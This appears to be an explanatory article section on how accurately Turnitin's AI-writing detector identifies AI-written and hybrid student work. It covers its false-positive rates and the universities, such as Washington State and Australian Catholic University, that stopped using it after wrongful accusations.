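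In 2023 Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors on 54 English texts. Turnitin gave them access to its detector, which scored highest of the 14, as Turnitin has reported. According to a summary by Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, the tools' overall accuracy ranged from 43% to 81%, and they tended to misclassify AI text as human. Turnitin also says its detector flagged no human text in that test, in Walters's test, or in a 2024 comparison on medical writing by Liu and colleagues. All three tests used the older AIW-1.

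More recent tests include papers written partly by people and partly by AI, which is probably closer to what many students hand in. Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company, ran 81 essays through Turnitin. People wrote some of the essays, ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini wrote others, and the rest combined human and AI text. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), the detector flagged none of the essays written entirely by people.

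The percentages were much less reliable. The AI score was often too high for essays that were 15% to 40% AI-written, and consistently too low for those that were 70% to 100% AI-written. The low scores are consistent with the 2023 experiment, and the high ones would be expected if AI sentences raise the scores of the human sentences around them. Overestimates could matter a good deal to a student whose course allows a little AI help, because an essay with 15% AI text that scores 25% gets a number and highlights instead of an asterisk.

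Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that papers with more AI writing did get higher scores, and that a small set of artificially mixed documents might not represent real submissions. Both points are fair. Atamhenwan suggests treating a score above 60% as one key indicator, to be weighed alongside the university's policies and the student's openness about using AI. Of the 22 test papers, 11 scored above 60%.

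Hadra and colleagues (2026) got poorer results from 192 texts, which included work by students of English as a foreign language, professional writing, AI output and hybrids. They used the detector's percentage to classify each text as human, hybrid or AI. Turnitin classified 61% of the texts correctly, compared with 69% for a competitor, Originality. Turnitin recognized only 31% of the hybrids, but Originality recognized just 2%.

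Turnitin's average recall over the three categories was 51%. With 31% for hybrids, its recall for the human and AI categories must have averaged

(3 × 51% − 31%) ÷ 2 = 61%

If Turnitin's detector recognized nearly all the human texts, as it did in the other tests, it put only about a quarter of the wholly AI-written texts in the AI category. Many of the rest may have scored too low for that category and been counted as hybrids. That would be a less serious error than missing them, and would fit what Atamhenwan found. Sorting texts into human, AI and hybrid is also a stricter test than counting how many AI-written documents the detector flags.

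Turnitin did worse on longer texts, which is unexpected because the software draws on the surrounding text. It also did worse on science than on the humanities. Hadra and colleagues concluded that neither detector was reliable enough to be the sole basis for a misconduct decision.

A paper presenting a rival detector, *SiBot*, includes a much smaller comparison, with one text of each kind. Turnitin gave 49% to a text written entirely by Gemini, and 0% to both a human text and a human text refined by AI. One Gemini text is very weak evidence, but its score is close to the average from 2023.

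Grammarly's detector has also given AI text similarly low scores. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 article introductions from their titles alone, and Grammarly's detector gave them an average score of 50%. Two other free tools, ZeroGPT and Phrasly, scored the same texts much higher, averaging about 92%. But they also gave scores of 20% to 25% to human-written introductions that GPT-4o had only been asked to check for spelling and punctuation, while Grammarly's gave those 3%.

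### Models newer than the detector

In November 2026, Turnitin listed 33 language models whose English text its detector can identify. The newest models on the list date from March 2026, so it leaves out all of the current leading models. It includes GPT-4o but not the original GPT-4.

A model's absence from the list doesn't prove that Turnitin misses its text. AIW-1 caught Llama-2 without being trained for it, and Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors often catch models they weren't trained on. They trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions and tested them on its next one. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way. They caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that was the newest of the 23.

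An outdated detector may therefore work well through several releases and then fail almost completely at the next, without markers noticing.

Retraining helps, but a single detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on all 23 versions still missed about a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. When they ran 23 separate detectors and flagged any abstract that at least one caught, they missed almost nothing but wrongly flagged about 12% of the human abstracts. They also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to about 80% for Muse-Glimmer.

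These numbers don't transfer directly to Turnitin. The texts were short scientific abstracts, most of them probably below Turnitin's 300-word minimum, and the models rewrote existing work instead of starting from an assignment. The study does show that a detector can have a very low false positive rate and still miss most of a new model's text. Detectors trained on versions of GPT-5.6 also failed on the older model's text, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Even if someone could put the 22 test papers through Turnitin again today, they might not score higher.

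### False positives

Turnitin ran AIW-2 on 719,877 student papers from before 2019 and labelled 0.51% of them (about 3,700) as AI-generated. AIW-1 had labelled 0.70%. This is by far the largest test of false positives, but it is the company's own, and the independent tests that found no false positives are too small to check it. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a test of 100 human-written papers would find no false positives about 60% of the time.

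The false positive rate also varies with the kind of writing. Turnitin tested for bias on about 9,000 texts from three public collections. AIW-2 wrongly labelled 0.86% of the texts by English learners and 0.87% of those by native speakers as AI-written. The figures for AIW-1 were 1.35% and 1.30%. Turnitin found no statistically significant difference between the two groups for either model. But AIW-1's rate exceeded the advertised 1% for both groups, so a university can't assume that the rate from one collection of papers will hold for its own.

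Critics of Turnitin often cite a much higher false-positive rate from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. The study ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written (Schnell 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

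Turnitin's detector was not one of the seven tested. The study is good evidence that detectors relying on predictable wording can penalize people with a smaller vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how often Turnitin's does so. Detectors differ far too much for an average to show how any one of them performs. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0.2% to 100% for several detectors tested on academic writing produced by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022.

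What a rate of 1% means for an accused student depends on how many papers in the pile AI really wrote. Take 1,000 papers, the 68% recall from the 2023 experiment and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | 100 papers AI-written | 10 papers AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 68 | 7 |
| Wrong flags | 9 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 12% | 59% |
| AI papers missed | 32 | 3 |

The detector performs equally well in both columns. With Turnitin's measured false positive rate of 0.51% instead of 1%, about 6% of flags would be wrong in the first column and about 43% in the second.

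Ordinary coursework is now probably closer to the first column. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Anh Do, cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. *US students lead AI writing use, Turnitin report finds* (Mitchell, 2026) summarizes Turnitin's own data, in which 9.8% of UK and 19.4% of US higher education submissions had an AI score above 80%. Neither source gives the true share of AI-written papers. The survey counts students, some of whom may have done this only once, and Turnitin's figures depend on the detector whose accuracy is in question. A small seminar where nearly everyone writes their own work could still be closer to the second column.

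### What universities did with the scores

Several universities did a simpler version of this calculation and then switched the detector off. According to Do, Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so a false positive rate of 1% implied about 750 wrongly flagged papers. The University of Waterloo dropped the detector in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on the unreliability of AI detectors, including work by Perkins and colleagues, and on bias against students whose first language is not English.

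Washington State University cancelled its contract for the detector in February 2026, and Vice Provost Bill Davis explained the decision to instructors in a memo (Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). The university had put 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in fall 2024, and Davis calculated that a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. His estimate treats every assessment as human-written. At a rate of 0.51%, there would be about 760 wrong flags. Davis also objected that students can't see their scores, so they can't raise a problem before the instructor does.

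The memo includes one figure from actual cases. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing board's cases about inappropriate AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector result with no other evidence. The board was judging whether there was enough evidence, and some of those students may well have used AI, so the 33% is not a false positive rate. The cases also don't represent all flagged papers, since an instructor had chosen to pursue each one.

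The figure is better evidence about instructors than about the detector. Washington State already barred them from basing a case solely on a detector score, but a third of the cases apparently rested on one anyway. On the faculty senate's forum, in *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, faculty members complained that the university was withdrawing the tool largely because of a use it had already prohibited. Some of them had used the score only as a prompt to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing, and they asked what would replace it in online courses with a lot of written work. The senate replied that the tool was being withdrawn mid-semester because that was when the subscription came up for renewal.

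Australian Catholic University had similar trouble on a larger scale. Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025) reported that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated, but said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Some students waited months for an outcome. RNZ (2025) reported that documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. When a paramedic student asked for further evidence, he received his own assignment again without the highlighting. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

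In England and Wales, students can take such disputes to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. In July 2025 it published summaries of four cases about alleged AI use, and it had upheld or partly upheld three of the complaints, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026). In a case involving Turnitin, it found that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The ombudsman could criticise the university's procedure on this point without testing the detector.
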